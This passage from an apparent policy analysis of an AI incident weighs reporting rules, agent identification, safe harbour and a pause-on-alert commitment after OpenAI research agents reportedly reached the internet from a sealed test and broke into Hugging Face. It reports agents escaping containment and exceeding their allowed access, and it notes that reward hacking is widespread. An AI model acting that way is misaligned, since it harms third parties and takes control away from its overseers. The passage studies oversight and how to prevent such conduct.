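The proposal on near misses would matter most for the warnings before the attack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that the field had no agreed definition of "incident" as of July 2025, and its own definition includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The events of 27 June and 5 July would probably qualify. But a rule that near misses must be reported relies on staff to recognise them, and on 27 June the staff closest to the problem did not think it serious enough to stop the run. A rule based on observable events, such as any agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, would depend less on their judgement. It might also produce a great many reports, since OpenAI describes reward hacking as present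 in all current leading models, and a regulator would need a way to sort them.

Better identification of agents would have helped Hugging Face, which announced the break-in on 16 July but did not learn until 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's. Preserving data would have been less useful on its own, because the investigators could not run the research model even though OpenAI kept it in restricted storage. A safe harbour might encourage a company to report a problem like the one in May while there is time to act. It could also protect a company that reports a problem but does little about it, so the protection should probably depend on what the company does after reporting.

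The proposal to check repairs would apply to OpenAI's new commitment that staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require a good reason to continue. Lund said Thiokol had abandoned that standard on the night before the *Challenger* launch. An outside inspector could test the rule by setting off a realistic false alert during an expensive training run and seeing whether anyone pauses it.
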